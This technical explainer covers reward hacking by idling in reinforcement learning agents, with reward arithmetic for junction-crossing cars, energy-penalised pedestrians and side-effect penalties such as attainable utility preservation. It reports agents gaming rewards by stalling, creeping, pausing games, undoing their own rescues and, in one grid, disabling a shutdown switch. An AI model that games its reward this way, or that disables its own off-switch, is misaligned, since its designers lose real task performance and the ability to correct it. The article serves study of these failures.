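# Reward hacking by idling: agents that wait for the time limit instead of acting

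## What idling to the time limit is

An agent idles to the time limit when it stands still, or moves too slowly to matter, until the clock ends the attempt, so it never makes the decision its designers built it to make. The behaviour occurs in agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score. It can appear when the score penalises failure much more heavily than waiting.

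Suppose a car that must cross a junction earns 1 point for reaching the far side, loses 10 for a crash, and loses 0.01 at every time step. An attempt to cross takes 20 steps whether or not the car crashes, and the simulation stops after 100 steps. A safe crossing therefore scores 1 − 0.20 = 0.80, a crash scores −10 − 0.20 = −10.20, and waiting out all 100 steps scores −1.00. If the car crosses safely only half of the time, its attempts average −4.70, so it scores better by waiting. If it crosses safely 95% of the time, its attempts average +0.25, so it scores better by crossing. The indifference point, the probability of success at which acting and idling score the same on average, lies between these two rates.

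*Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Isele, Rahimi and colleagues, 2017) used these rewards to train simulated cars at junctions without traffic lights, with steps of 0.2 seconds and a cap of 100 steps, or 20 seconds. (The 20-step crossing is a round figure. The better driver in the experiment averaged 4.6 to 5.4 seconds, waiting included, in the four easier scenarios.) The cars did not settle into idling, so a reward that can favor waiting is not enough by itself to produce a car that waits. On the hardest road, six lanes with dense traffic, the better driver crossed in 98.46% of 10,000 trials.

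### Episodes, returns and time limits

An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from a starting state to an ending. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a map from each state to a probability distribution over actions, so the choice can be random. After each step the agent receives a number, the *reward*, and the sum of the rewards in an episode is the *return*. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, which is the average over many episodes.

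The *time limit* is the number of steps after which an episode stops whatever has happened. For a limit of T steps, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write the return from step t onwards as

G = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + … + γ^(T−t−1)R(T)

R is the reward at each step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. With γ = 1 the return is a plain sum, as in the junction figures above. Idling depends on the sum leaving out everything after step T. A car still parked at step 100 receives no further penalty for not crossing, unless the designer adds one.

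*Handling Time Limits*, a page in the Farama Foundation's documentation for Gymnasium, a library of simulated tasks, distinguishes two ways an episode can end. *Termination* is an ending that belongs to the task, such as a success, a failure, or a robot falling over. *Truncation* is an ending imposed from outside the task. A time limit can cause either. If a car must cross within 20 seconds to succeed, the limit is part of the task, and reaching it counts as termination. If the limit exists only so that the next simulation can start, reaching it counts as truncation. In both cases, the episode is a *time-out*.

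The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* gives, as one reason for time limits, keeping an agent from wandering in circles forever or doing nothing. The limit ends such an episode, but it also caps the total penalty for inaction. At the junction, the penalty for waiting can never exceed 1.00. Without a limit, the undiscounted penalty would grow for as long as the car waited.

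### Reward hacking

An agent hacks its reward when it scores highly on the reward as written without producing the result the designer intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this "specification gaming", in an article of the same name, and define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red brick's bottom face. The arm flipped the red brick over, which raised that face without stacking the bricks.

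Idling is a form of reward hacking when waiting scores higher than the act the designer wanted. It is unusual because most well-known hacks collect reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour, describes an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. Another agent, playing Pokémon Red, earned reward for screens it had not seen before. It stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water and flowers kept producing new screens. It might have looked idle, but it was collecting reward by staying, and it moved on when the threshold for what counted as new was raised. The car at the junction waits only because waiting holds its loss to 1.00, so it is more like the program that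 paused a game of Tetris indefinitely when it was about to lose.

Knox and colleagues object to the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" because, in their view, both unfairly blame the agent, which is correctly optimising a flawed measure of performance. They seem to be right about the cause. Krakovna and colleagues also trace the behaviour to a badly specified task and not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. Dharna and colleagues similarly remark that agents for the dungeon game NetHack, which stayed on the early levels killing monsters for points, did not know that anyone disapproved. "Reward hacking" is still the common name, and it does little harm as a label for a mismatch between a reward and an intention. But the objection is worth remembering with idling, since it is easy to say that a car "refuses" to cross when it is only maximising its reward.

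### Standing still and creeping

The simpler form of idling is standing still. *MILER* (2026) trains a driving agent in simulation and calls remaining stationary a "trivial solution" that may look like the safest policy. Its training starts with milder penalties to keep the agent from settling on that solution. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reports that, without intervention, its driver model would converge on braking to a standstill to prevent collisions. In both papers, engineers describe a tendency they designed against, which is weaker evidence than a measured rate of idling.

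Idling also includes movement that achieves nothing. In a navigation task for a wheeled robot, *Double Deep Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Low Dimensional Sensing Mapless Navigation* (2023) defines "idle" as 500 steps without reaching the target or hitting anything. By this definition, a robot that circles in an empty corner is as idle as one that never moves. The robot gets a reward of 0 for idling, −20 for a collision and +200 for reaching the target.

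Creeping is harder to spot than parking because a check that looks only for parked cars would miss it. Suppose the junction is 60 metres ahead and the episode ends after 50 seconds. A car that stays below 1.2 metres per second (60 / 50), roughly a slow walk, never reaches the point where it must decide whether to cross. At 1.1 metres per second, it is still 5 metres short when time runs out and has faced no risk from crossing traffic. The time limit matters as much as the speed. If the episode lasted 100 seconds, the same car would reach the junction after about 55 seconds and have to decide whether to cross.

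Slow driving is not always creeping in this sense. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that combining rewards for lane keeping and safety can leave an agent persistently following other cars at low speed. This is poor driving, but the car may still arrive. Sometimes the designer wants a slow approach. In a second experiment, Isele and colleagues placed objects that blocked the view of the road, raised the time limit to 60 seconds, and let one car wait, edge forward or go. They also call this edging forward creeping, but it ends in a decision. With obstructions 90 metres long, the car that could edge forward succeeded in 96.3% of trials, against 26.3% for a car that could only wait or go.

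Low speed can also make driving scores misleading. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) steers simulated drivers towards chosen behaviours and scores how strongly they respond. An early version of the model did well on the speed score by suppressing motion, and most of the steered drivers stalled, moving less than 0.1 metres in a step. The paper calls this reward hacking, and it interprets the score alongside the share of stalled drivers and their speed relative to recorded traffic. It also describes a "slow-equals-safe confound", in which a car looks safe because it hardly moves.

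### Three questions that separate a hack from its look-alikes

Watching a car sit still on a screen doesn't show why it isn't moving. It helps to ask whether the reward ranks waiting above the intended action, whether the designer would rank them the same way, and whether the agent could have acted well.

The first question requires a comparison with the best policy open to the agent, not with its present skill. A teaching exercise in *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) shows the difference. An agent learned to walk to a goal on a map with pits, and the instructors then raised the reward for ending in a pit to +5. The agent ended in a pit in all ten training runs. Although this resembles a reward hack, the agent had failed to explore, and the reward as written still favoured the goal. The instructors checked this with value iteration, a method that computes the best achievable return from every state.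 The best policy walked to the goal for a return of 6.38, while a pit was worth only about 4.0.

For the second question, Knox and colleagues suggest changing the behaviour that looks wrong as little as possible so that it no longer looks wrong, then computing the return of both versions. If the version that people judge to be worse has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

Waiting becomes a clear hack if the junction task adds a bonus of 0.06 for every step the car waits outside the junction, which leaves 0.05 after the 0.01 time penalty. Waiting to the end then earns 100 × 0.05 = 5.00. A flawless crossing earns 0.80 if it starts at once, and 80 × 0.05 + 0.80 = 4.80 if it is put off until the last 20 steps. Waiting therefore earns a higher reward than even the most skilled crossing on an empty road, although the designer still wants the car to cross.

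With the original numbers, the label is harder to apply because it depends on how bad a crash really is, which the reward may not reflect. A flawless crossing scores 0.80 and waiting scores −1.00, so waiting is the better option only for a car that would crash often. If traffic or poor sensors leave the car no way to do better, most designers of a real car would also want it to stay put, and the waiting is *justified caution*. Knox and colleagues note that human drivers do the same when they decline to drive in severe weather. In a computer game, where a crash damages nothing, the designer might well want the car to try crossing, in which case the same waiting is a hack.

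Pardo and colleagues built a small grid in which doing nothing is sometimes correct. Two corners give rewards of 50 and 20, each move loses 1 point, staying in place loses nothing, and the episode ends after three steps. An agent that starts more than three moves from either corner can only lose points by moving. An agent that received the remaining time as input learned to stay in place in such cases, while an agent without that input headed for the nearest corner anyway and lost points.

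In a *trap in learning*, the reward favors crossing, as the designer intended, and the car could learn to cross well, but training leaves it parked. Knox and colleagues describe a "conservative local optimum of not moving". If crashes are penalized heavily, the algorithm may correctly learn that its current policy is not safe enough for driving, and get stuck there. For the car that crashes in half of its attempts, waiting is the better choice for now, but it gets no practice at crossing while it waits.

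A *software fault* can produce the same pattern. Many learning algorithms rely on *bootstrapping*, which uses the agent's own estimate of future reward in place of rewards it has not yet seen. That estimate should be zero after a termination but not after a truncation, which cuts off a task that would have continued. Older versions of Gym, the library that preceded Gymnasium, reported both endings through one signal, and much code treated them alike. In July 2022, the Farama Foundation looked at the top four search results for tutorials on one popular algorithm and found that only one handled the two correctly. In a junction task with a truncating limit, the faulty code assigns zero future reward to a car still waiting at step 100. This makes idling look better than it is if the car would have continued to be penalized for waiting, and makes the car's position look worse than it is if it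 was about to cross safely. In both cases, the code needs to be fixed, and the reward can stay the same.

Leaving the remaining time out of the agent's input is a related fault. Pardo and colleagues give a two-state example in which staying in the first state earns no reward, and jumping to the second earns a reward of 1 but then incurs a penalty of 1 for every remaining step. The best policy is to wait and jump at the last moment. An agent that cannot tell how much time is left cannot do this, and its best feasible policy is to stay in the first state until the end.

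| Case | Does the reward rank waiting higher? | Would the designer? | Could the agent have acted well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hack | Yes | No | Yes |
| Justified caution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trap in learning | No | No | Yes |
| Software fault | No, for the task as intended | No | Yes, once the code is right |

Some waiting involves no learning. Isele and colleagues compared their trained cars with a rule-based driver that crosses only when its estimated time to a collision exceeds a threshold, which they tuned until it never crashed. On the six-lane road it crossed in 39.2% of trials, not far above the 29.9% of a random policy, and since it had no collisions, it must have timed out in the rest. Based on the published averages, it would have earned about −0.46 per episode under the trained cars' reward, against about +0.50 for the better trained car. Crossing therefore earned more than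 waiting, and the trained car's results show that crossing was possible. The rule-based driver timed out because its rule often kept it waiting until the road was completely clear.

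## When doing nothing earns the higher return

Idling is the best policy when no other policy available to the agent has a higher expected return. In the simplest case, every reward is zero or negative and the null action always earns zero. An agent that always takes the null action then has a return of 0, and no other policy can do better because a sum with no positive terms cannot exceed 0. This holds for any time limit, any discount factor and any level of skill. A driving reward of −10 for a crash and −1 for leaving the lane has this form, provided that a parked car incurs neither penalty. Even a perfect driver could only match the parked car's return of 0, so the reward would not favour making the trip.

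The null action has to earn zero in every state it leads to, but sometimes it doesn't. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the null action as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step, and points out that this leads to a crash for a car on a winding road. At the junction, a car can safely do nothing before the crossing, but not when it is halfway across.

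### The indifference point

Most rewards include something positive, so the comparison depends on how likely the agent is to get it. In the junction example, a car that attempts the crossing succeeds with probability p, and pays 0.20 in step costs either way. Its expected return is

p − 10(1 − p) − 0.20 = 11p − 10.2

Waiting earns −1. The two are equal when 11p = 9.2, which puts the indifference point at 9.2 / 11, or 83.6%.

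The same steps work for any numbers. Let g be the reward for success, k the cost of a crash, c the step cost, n the number of steps that a crossing takes and T the time limit. Crossing earns pg − (1 − p)k − cn and waiting earns −cT, so the indifference point is

p* = (k − c(T − n)) / (g + k)

The term c(T − n) is the total step penalty that the car avoids by ending the episode early. In the example it is 0.01 × 80 = 0.80.

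| Junction task | Crossing earns | Waiting earns | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 11p − 10.2 | −1 | 83.6% |
| No step cost | 11p − 10 | 0 | 90.9% |
| Limit of 300 steps | 11p − 10.2 | −3 | 65.5% |
| Limit of 1,020 steps | 11p − 10.2 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Crash costs 100 | 101p − 100.2 | −1 | 98.2% |
| Crash costs 1 | 2p − 1.2 | −1 | 10.0% |

Without a step penalty, waiting loses nothing, and the car needs ten safe crossings to make up for each crash. The indifference point, where crossing and waiting earn the same return, is therefore a 90.9% (10 / 11) chance of crossing safely. With a step penalty, a longer time limit lowers the return from waiting but not from crossing, so each extra 100 steps lowers the indifference point by about 9 percentage points. At 1,020 steps, waiting earns the same return as a certain crash. Beyond that, the car would score higher by driving straight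 into traffic than by waiting, because a crash stops the step penalties.

A low indifference point discourages idling, but it also lets crossing earn more than idling at higher crash rates. At 83.6%, crossing earns more even if the car crashes in almost one attempt in six, and with a limit of 300 steps it does so even at about one crash in three. Lengthening the episode to discourage idling therefore roughly doubles the crash rate at which crossing still earns more. Rewards for progress and penalties for timing out also move the indifference point, and they can cause the same problem.

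Raising the crash penalty to 100 might better reflect the real harm, but only very skilled cars would then have a reason to cross. The success rate above which crossing earns more than waiting would rise from 83.6% to 98.2%, just below the 98.46% that Isele and colleagues' better car achieved on the six-lane road.

These figures apply at the start of the episode. Once the car has waited t steps, it has already incurred those step penalties, so crossing avoids fewer of them. The indifference point becomes (9.2 + 0.01t) / 11, which rises to 90.9% at step 80, the last step at which the car can start crossing and still finish in time. A car with a steady 85% chance of success should cross at once, but after waiting more than 15 steps, it gets a higher expected return by waiting until time runs out.

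In real traffic, the chance of a safe crossing changes as gaps open and close, so waiting for a better gap is sensible and isn't idling. A wait of 40 steps lowers the return by 0.40, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe crossing by more than 3.6 percentage points (0.40 / 11). The best policy may be to wait for a good gap, cross if one comes, and time out otherwise. A calculation with a single probability p leaves out that option, so it gives the right answer only when waiting does not improve the odds.

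### What discounting changes

With a discount factor γ below 1, the values of the crossing and the crash shrink equally, because both arrive at step 20. The step costs of waiting run on to step 100, and discounting shrinks the late ones most. The indifference point becomes

p* = (k − cγ(1 − γ^(T − n)) / (1 − γ)) / (g + k)

This is the earlier formula with the T − n avoided steps replaced by a smaller, discounted number. At γ = 0.99, the 80 avoided steps count as 54.7, and the indifference point rises from 83.6% to 85.9%.

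Discounting has a much larger effect when the time limit is long. With 300 steps, the indifference point is 82.4% at γ = 0.99, compared with 65.5% without discounting. Removing the limit would lower it only to 81.9%, because the discounted step penalties for waiting forever total just 1.00. Lengthening the episode therefore does little to discourage waiting unless γ is very close to 1. At γ = 0.999, the indifference point with a 300-step limit is 68.7%, much closer to the undiscounted figure.

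With no step cost, discounting does not change whether waiting or crossing earns the higher return. Waiting earns 0 at any discount factor, and crossing has a positive value only when p is above 90.9%.

### When effort costs more than waiting

A car idles at the junction because crossing is risky, and a good enough driver would cross. But if the reward penalizes effort, idling can be optimal however skilled the agent is. Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem with simulated pedestrians in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*. People tend to walk at a speed that keeps their energy use low, so the natural reward for a realistic pedestrian is the negative of the energy it uses.

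In the paper's basic model, a person moving at speed v uses energy at the rate

e_s + e_w v²

per second. The first term is the energy that a person uses even at rest, and the second rises with the square of speed. Typical values, per kilogram of body mass, are e_s = 2.23 and e_w = 1.26.

A walk of distance d takes d/v seconds, so it uses d(e_s/v + e_w v) of energy in total. Slowing down increases the first term because the walk takes longer, while speeding up increases the second. The total is lowest where the two terms are equal, at v* = √(e_s/e_w), which is about 1.3 metres per second for the typical values. At that speed, movement uses as much energy as rest does, so a walker burns energy twice as fast as someone standing still.

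The condition for idling follows directly. The walk takes d/v* seconds at double the resting rate, and standing still takes T seconds at the resting rate. Standing still is cheaper when

T < 2d/v*

Walking to a goal 13 metres away at 1.3 metres per second takes 10 seconds and uses as much energy as 20 seconds of rest. If the episode ends in less than 20 seconds, the best policy under this reward is to stand still, even for a pedestrian who could reach the goal with no risk of failure. The designer wants the pedestrian to walk, so standing still is a reward hack, not justified caution.

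The crowd experiments had a time limit of 20 seconds (200 steps of 0.1 seconds). If only energy counted, a pedestrian more than 13 metres from its goal would therefore have done better to stand still. Other people in the way would lower that threshold, since going around them takes extra energy.

One remedy is to set T above 2d/v*. Kwiatkowski and colleagues object that this makes every episode more than twice as long as the walk needs to be, which slows training. Designers also can't easily predict how much longer the best route will be in a crowd.

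Discounting also favours standing still, because the pedestrian spends the extra energy of walking first and gets the benefit, an end to all energy use, later. Suppose γ is 0.99 for each 0.1-second step and there is no time limit. The first 100 steps then carry 63% of the total weight of an endless episode. Walking the 13 metres doubles the rate of energy use during those steps, so it uses 1.27 times as much discounted energy as standing still forever. At this distance, every speed above zero uses more discounted energy than standing still. For shorter distances, the best speed can lie between zero and v*, so the pedestrian walks too slowly.

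#### Two penalties for not finishing

Kwiatkowski and colleagues propose an extra penalty at the end of the episode for each pedestrian that has not arrived. The penalty has two versions, both based on the energy the rest of the trip would take.

The "optimal" version assumes that the pedestrian would walk the remaining distance in a straight line at v*, and applies a penalty of 2d√(e_s e_w), where d is now the distance left. Without discounting, this removes the reason to stand still on an open path, because a pedestrian that never moves is penalized for the whole walk as well as for the energy it used at rest. But the penalty ignores obstacles, so a pedestrian that walks most of the way and meets a dense crowd might get a higher return by stopping than by pushing through.

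The "average" version estimates the remaining cost from the pedestrian's average speed towards the goal so far, so a slower pedestrian gets a larger penalty. Because this speed can be close to zero, or negative for a pedestrian that has moved away from its goal, the version uses a minimum of 0.1 metres per second. With typical values, a pedestrian that never leaves its starting point 13 metres from the goal would get a penalty of about 290 units under this version and about 44 under the optimal one.

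#### What the pedestrians did

The experiments covered five scenes, with 20 to 50 pedestrians in each. The pedestrians crossed a circle, walked in opposite directions along a corridor, met at a crossing, squeezed through a gap, or waited for a moving obstacle to clear their path. Each reward was used in eight training runs per scene, and the results were scored by energy used plus the average version of the penalty, so lower is better.

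| Training reward | Circle | Crossing | Corridor | Moving obstacle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, no progress reward | 459.5 | 454.0 | 450.7 | 463.3 | 460.3 |
| Energy with progress reward | 67.1 | 81.3 | 102.8 | 108.3 | 106.4 |
| Progress and speed limit first, then energy | 58.2 | 66.4 | 77.6 | 111.0 | 95.0 |

The first row is the score of pedestrians that stand still. All three rewards also included a one-time bonus for reaching the goal and a penalty for collisions, so a goal bonus was evidently not enough to get them moving. The difference between the first two rows is a progress reward for each bit of distance gained. Its size was chosen so that the best speed no longer depends on the discount factor. At that size, not counting the goal bonus, walking straight to the goal at v* earns exactly zero at every step, and any other speed earns less.

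Most of the score in the first row comes from the penalty. Twenty seconds of rest uses about 45 units at the typical value of e_s, while crowds that reached their goals in the circle scene used about 50 units by the basic energy model. On energy alone, standing still would probably have scored slightly better than walking. The penalty was added to the score to prevent this kind of hack.

In a further experiment in the circle scene, Kwiatkowski and colleagues took pedestrians that had already learned to walk to their goals and switched them to an energy reward with γ = 0.99 and no progress reward. Without a penalty for not finishing, the pedestrians soon stood still for the whole episode, whether or not they could earn the goal bonus. This is stronger evidence than the table, because these pedestrians stopped walking even though they already knew how.

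With the average penalty, some agents still reached their goals, though less often than before. With the optimal penalty, they approached the goal slowly and took advantage of the milder penalty at the end. Discounting may be part of the reason, because at γ = 0.99 a penalty at step 200 has only 13% of its full weight, and this penalty was already small.

Without discounting, pedestrians trained on energy alone still walked as well as before. Walking may not have been the best policy in that setting, though. A pedestrian already moving at v* uses more energy if it slows down a little, so gradual learning could have kept it walking even if standing still would have used slightly less energy.

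Penalizing effort also produced some useful waiting. In the scene with the moving obstacle, pedestrians that first trained with a speed limit rushed to get in front of the obstacle, while those that trained on energy and progress from the start waited for it to pass or walked behind it. A version of the energy and progress reward that also penalized acceleration had the best score in the scene, 85.1.

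### When the penalty is for changing things

A third kind of reward is designed to make inaction attractive. A robot told to cross a room may break a vase if its reward doesn't mention vases, and a designer can't list everything the robot should leave alone. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), a general penalty for such side effects. AUP penalizes actions that change what the agent could later achieve.

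The designer gives the agent its main reward R and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each auxiliary goal i, the agent learns Q_i(s, a), the return it could still expect on that goal after taking action a in state s. The method compares this with Q_i(s, ∅), the return it could expect after doing nothing for one step. The new reward is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

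Breaking a vase rules out every goal that involves an intact vase, so it changes many of the Q values and incurs a large penalty. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. If the agent does nothing, the two Q values for each goal are identical, so the penalty is zero.

#### Why the comparison is with doing nothing

The baseline can be the world's starting state instead of inaction, but the agent is then penalized for changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Under two of the three penalties they tried with this baseline, including one based on attainable utility, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, because doing nothing would have incurred a penalty.

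Another option is to compare the world with how it would look if the agent had done nothing since the start. Complete inaction then brings no penalty, but this causes a different problem. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. Under most of the penalties, it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because a broken vase matched the world in which it had never acted.

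At each step, AUP compares the chosen action with one step of inaction from the current state. The agent is therefore penalized only once for saving the vase and has no reason to undo the rescue. Turner and colleagues designed AUP so that inaction never incurs a penalty, and they count this among its advantages.

#### What happens as the weight grows

*Conservative Agency* tested the method on small grids with a limit of 20 steps. In four of the five, the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal square, which also ended the episode. When λ was above 1, the agent never ended the episode by reaching the goal. The reason is simple arithmetic. Once the episode is over, the agent can't achieve any auxiliary goal, so all the Q values for that action are zero. The penalty fraction is then exactly 1, and reaching the goal earns

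1 − λ

At the default weight of λ = 0.67, the reward after the side-effect penalty is 0.33. Above λ = 1 it is negative, and no reward in the task is positive. Doing nothing earns zero, so the penalty makes inaction optimal at any time limit, which is the simplest case of idling. At very small weights, the penalty was too weak to prevent side effects, and on the grid with a movable crate the agent began to push the crate into a corner where it could not be retrieved.

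*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved to SafeLife, a set of much larger grid tasks based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells, and the paper measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells that did not affect the reward. The method used one auxiliary goal, left out the scaling term in the denominator, and raised λ gradually during training.

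On the task used to tune the method, the agent with a final penalty weight of 0.1 earned 98% of the return of an agent without the penalty, with just over half of its side effects. On a harder task where new cells kept appearing at random, it earned 111% of the unpenalized agent's reward, with 39% of the side effects. On another task, with more green cells to avoid, it had 63% of the side effects but earned less reward, and its episodes averaged about 780 steps, compared with 472 for the unpenalized agent.

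The researchers then tried final weights of 0.5, 1 and 5 on the first task. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and as the weight increased further, it stopped moving altogether. They write that if the penalty for side effects is too large, the agent has no time to adapt its policy and chooses inaction to escape the penalty. This differs from the arithmetic explanation for the small grids. If they are right, the SafeLife agent may have failed to learn a careful policy that might still have earned a positive return. The experiment doesn't settle this because nobody computed the best policy for those weights.

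#### Why some inaction is intended

A designer using AUP may accept an agent that does nothing at first. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, treats the weight λ as a rough expression of how badly the designer thinks the main reward might be wrong. A designer with serious doubts can start with a high weight, at which the agent does little or nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. If the weight is too high, the robot stands still, which is easier to correct than damage such as a broken vase.

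Turner and colleagues also say that AUP seems to encourage passivity, which they count in its favour. One of their grids has a switch that the agent can disable to avoid being shut down. Disabling it greatly changes what the agent could achieve on almost any goal, so a penalty for such changes favours leaving the switch alone. The version of AUP that looked several steps ahead left it alone, even though this kept it from reaching its goal. The version that looked only one step ahead disabled the switch unless λ was above 1.

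The thesis also studies an agent that won't learn its true goal until a human announces it. Turner proves that the agent's best policy until then balances the reward it expects on average against its ability to pursue whichever goal the human reveals. This result supports caution, but not always standing still. In one of his examples, a driver without a passenger benefits from moving somewhere convenient for many possible passengers.

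Whether an idle AUP agent is hacking its reward therefore depends on what the designer wanted at that value of λ. An agent that waits while its designer lowers λ from a high starting value behaves as planned. If the designer chose λ = 2 for the small grids and expected the agent to reach the goal, the same waiting would be a reward hack.

Choosing the weight by hand is a weak point of the method. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight λ while the agent runs and gives statistical guarantees on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. An agent that never acts could satisfy such a guarantee wherever inaction is harmless, so the designer would still need to check separately that the agent completes its task.

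## Why a learning agent settles on waiting

A learning agent can get stuck waiting because training compares waiting with acting at the agent's current level of skill. Early in training, the agent may fail so often that waiting earns more reward, and acting less gives it less chance to improve.

### How the junction car gets trapped

The car must cross safely in 83.6% of its attempts before crossing earns more than waiting. Suppose it attempts a crossing in a fraction q of its episodes and waits in the rest. If its attempts succeed with probability p, its average return is

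−1 + q(11p − 9.2)

For a beginner with p = 0.5, the bracket equals −3.7, so the car gets a higher average return by attempting less. Cutting q from 50% to 1% raises that return from −2.85 to −1.04. This looks like progress on a training curve, although the car has only learned to attempt less often.

The car could also raise its return by driving better, but it gains less from improving as its attempts become rarer. One extra percentage point of success adds 0.11q to the average return, which is 0.055 when the car attempts half of the time and 0.0011 when it attempts 1% of the time. The car's practice falls in the same proportion. If it needed 2,000 more attempts to reach 83.6% success, that would take 4,000 episodes at the higher attempt rate and 200,000 at the lower one.

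Early bad luck can make a car settle on waiting even if it already drives well enough to cross. A car with a true success rate of 90% should cross, since its attempts average −0.30. But if it crashes once in its first six attempts, its running average drops below −1, and crossing looks worse than waiting. The chance of at least one crash in six attempts is 47%. If the car then stops trying to cross, it never gets the safe crossings that would correct its estimate.

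Most learning algorithms take some random actions, so the car still occasionally tries to cross. But the same randomness may make these attempts worse than the car's normal driving. If the car chooses between "drive" and "stop" at every step and picks at random on 10% of steps, it has a 64% chance of at least one unintended stop during a 20-step crossing, possibly in the path of traffic.

A learning agent may settle on waiting, but it doesn't always. The cars that Isele and colleagues trained with these rewards learned to cross even the six-lane road.

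### A network that put off its answer

Dietz (2020), in *Interaction Networks*, describes the same trap in a system unrelated to driving. At each step, a reinforcement learner chooses whether to run one of several small neural networks or submit an answer. In one experiment, the system had to read a list of items one at a time, combine each with a running memory, and submit the result. The number of steps was unlimited, so Dietz added a penalty for taking too long and another for a wrong answer.

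The penalty for a wrong answer had to stay small, because if the expected reward turned negative at any point in training, the system could learn to delay its answer for as long as possible without triggering the lateness penalty. It could unlearn this without help, but that could take a very long time, because a system that submits nothing receives almost no reward to learn from.

Dietz mentions this trap in a note on tuning, without saying how many runs got stuck or for how long. The system also never learned the task properly. A simpler experiment in the same paper shows how long a poor habit can last. The system used the same network for every problem, which was the right choice half of the time, and random exploration took about 100,000 steps to break the habit. When the learner had direct access to the inputs, which made the best solution one step shorter, it needed only about 10,000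 steps.

### Agents that cannot see the time left

The time limit can distort an agent's estimates of what waiting is worth. A *time-unaware* agent does not receive the remaining time as input, so it cannot distinguish between two situations that differ only in the time left. Pardo and colleagues point out that the limit then looks like a random ending whose apparent frequency depends on the agent's own behaviour. For example, if an agent stays in its starting state for a whole episode of T steps, the episode ends there once in T steps, whereas it never ends there if the agent always moves away.

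A parked car at the junction therefore sees one ending in every 100 steps. If it learns by bootstrapping, without discounting, its estimate V of the value of waiting settles where

V = −0.01 + 0.99V

which gives −1.00 at every step. The true value is −1.00 only at the start, and it shrinks to −0.01 by the last step. Late in the episode, the time-unaware car overestimates the penalty for further waiting and may begin a crossing that it has no time to finish.

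A *time-aware* agent receives the remaining time and can learn the right value for each step, but it can still learn to idle. In the earlier calculation, a car with an 85% success rate should stop trying to cross once it has waited more than 15 steps, and only a time-aware car can learn this. Knowing the remaining time helps an agent choose when to wait, and in some tasks it makes waiting more common.

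In the two-state task described earlier, which Pardo and colleagues call the "last moment" problem, the return depends on when the agent jumps. With a limit of 10 steps, jumping at once gives a return of −8, staying put gives 0, and jumping on the last step gives +1, because the episode ends before any penalty.

#### Value that leaks from goals out of reach

In the grid with two rewarding corners and a 3-step limit, the time-unaware agent made the opposite mistake to idling and moved when it should have stayed put. Pardo and colleagues traced this to bootstrapping. A cell next to the 50-point corner has a value of 49, after the 1-point penalty for moving. For cells farther away, the agent's estimate settles at

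v(s) = ⅔(−1 + γ × best neighbouring value) + ⅓(−1)

because the episode continues after two-thirds of its moves and ends after the rest. With γ = 0.99, this gives about 31 for a cell two moves from the corner, 20 for three moves and 12 for four. The corner is out of reach from four moves away, so the true value of heading there is negative. But the positive estimate has leaked outwards from cell to cell, and the agent sets off anyway. Methods that learn only from complete returns avoid this leak, although without the remaining time they still cannot solve the last-moment problem.

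#### Larger tests

Like the junction, a task called Queue of Cars has a time limit and a risk of collision, but it has no penalty for colliding. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. A car starts nine places from the exit, behind a queue. At each step it can stay in the queue, with a 50% chance of moving up one place, or overtake, with an 80% chance of moving up one place and a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. A car that always stays in the queue takes 18 steps on average to reach the exit. A car that always overtakes reaches it about 35% of the time, if the remaining 10% of overtaking moves leave the car where it was.

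The time-aware agent learned to adjust its overtaking to the distance and time left. Time-unaware agents learned fixed mixtures of the two actions, which differed between training runs. Idling never helps here, because a time-out and a collision both earn 0 and any chance of reaching the exit is worth more. The junction car has a reason to wait only because a crash earns much less than a time-out.

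Pardo and colleagues also compared time-aware and time-unaware agents on 19 simulated robot tasks, nearly all limited to 1,000 steps, using ten training runs for each. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two kinds of agent often performed equally well at first, but the time-unaware ones later stopped improving in some tasks. As these agents got better at staying upright, they reached the time limit more often, so the same situation appeared to lead to very different returns. This problem was worse without discounting, and the time-unaware agents often failed badly.

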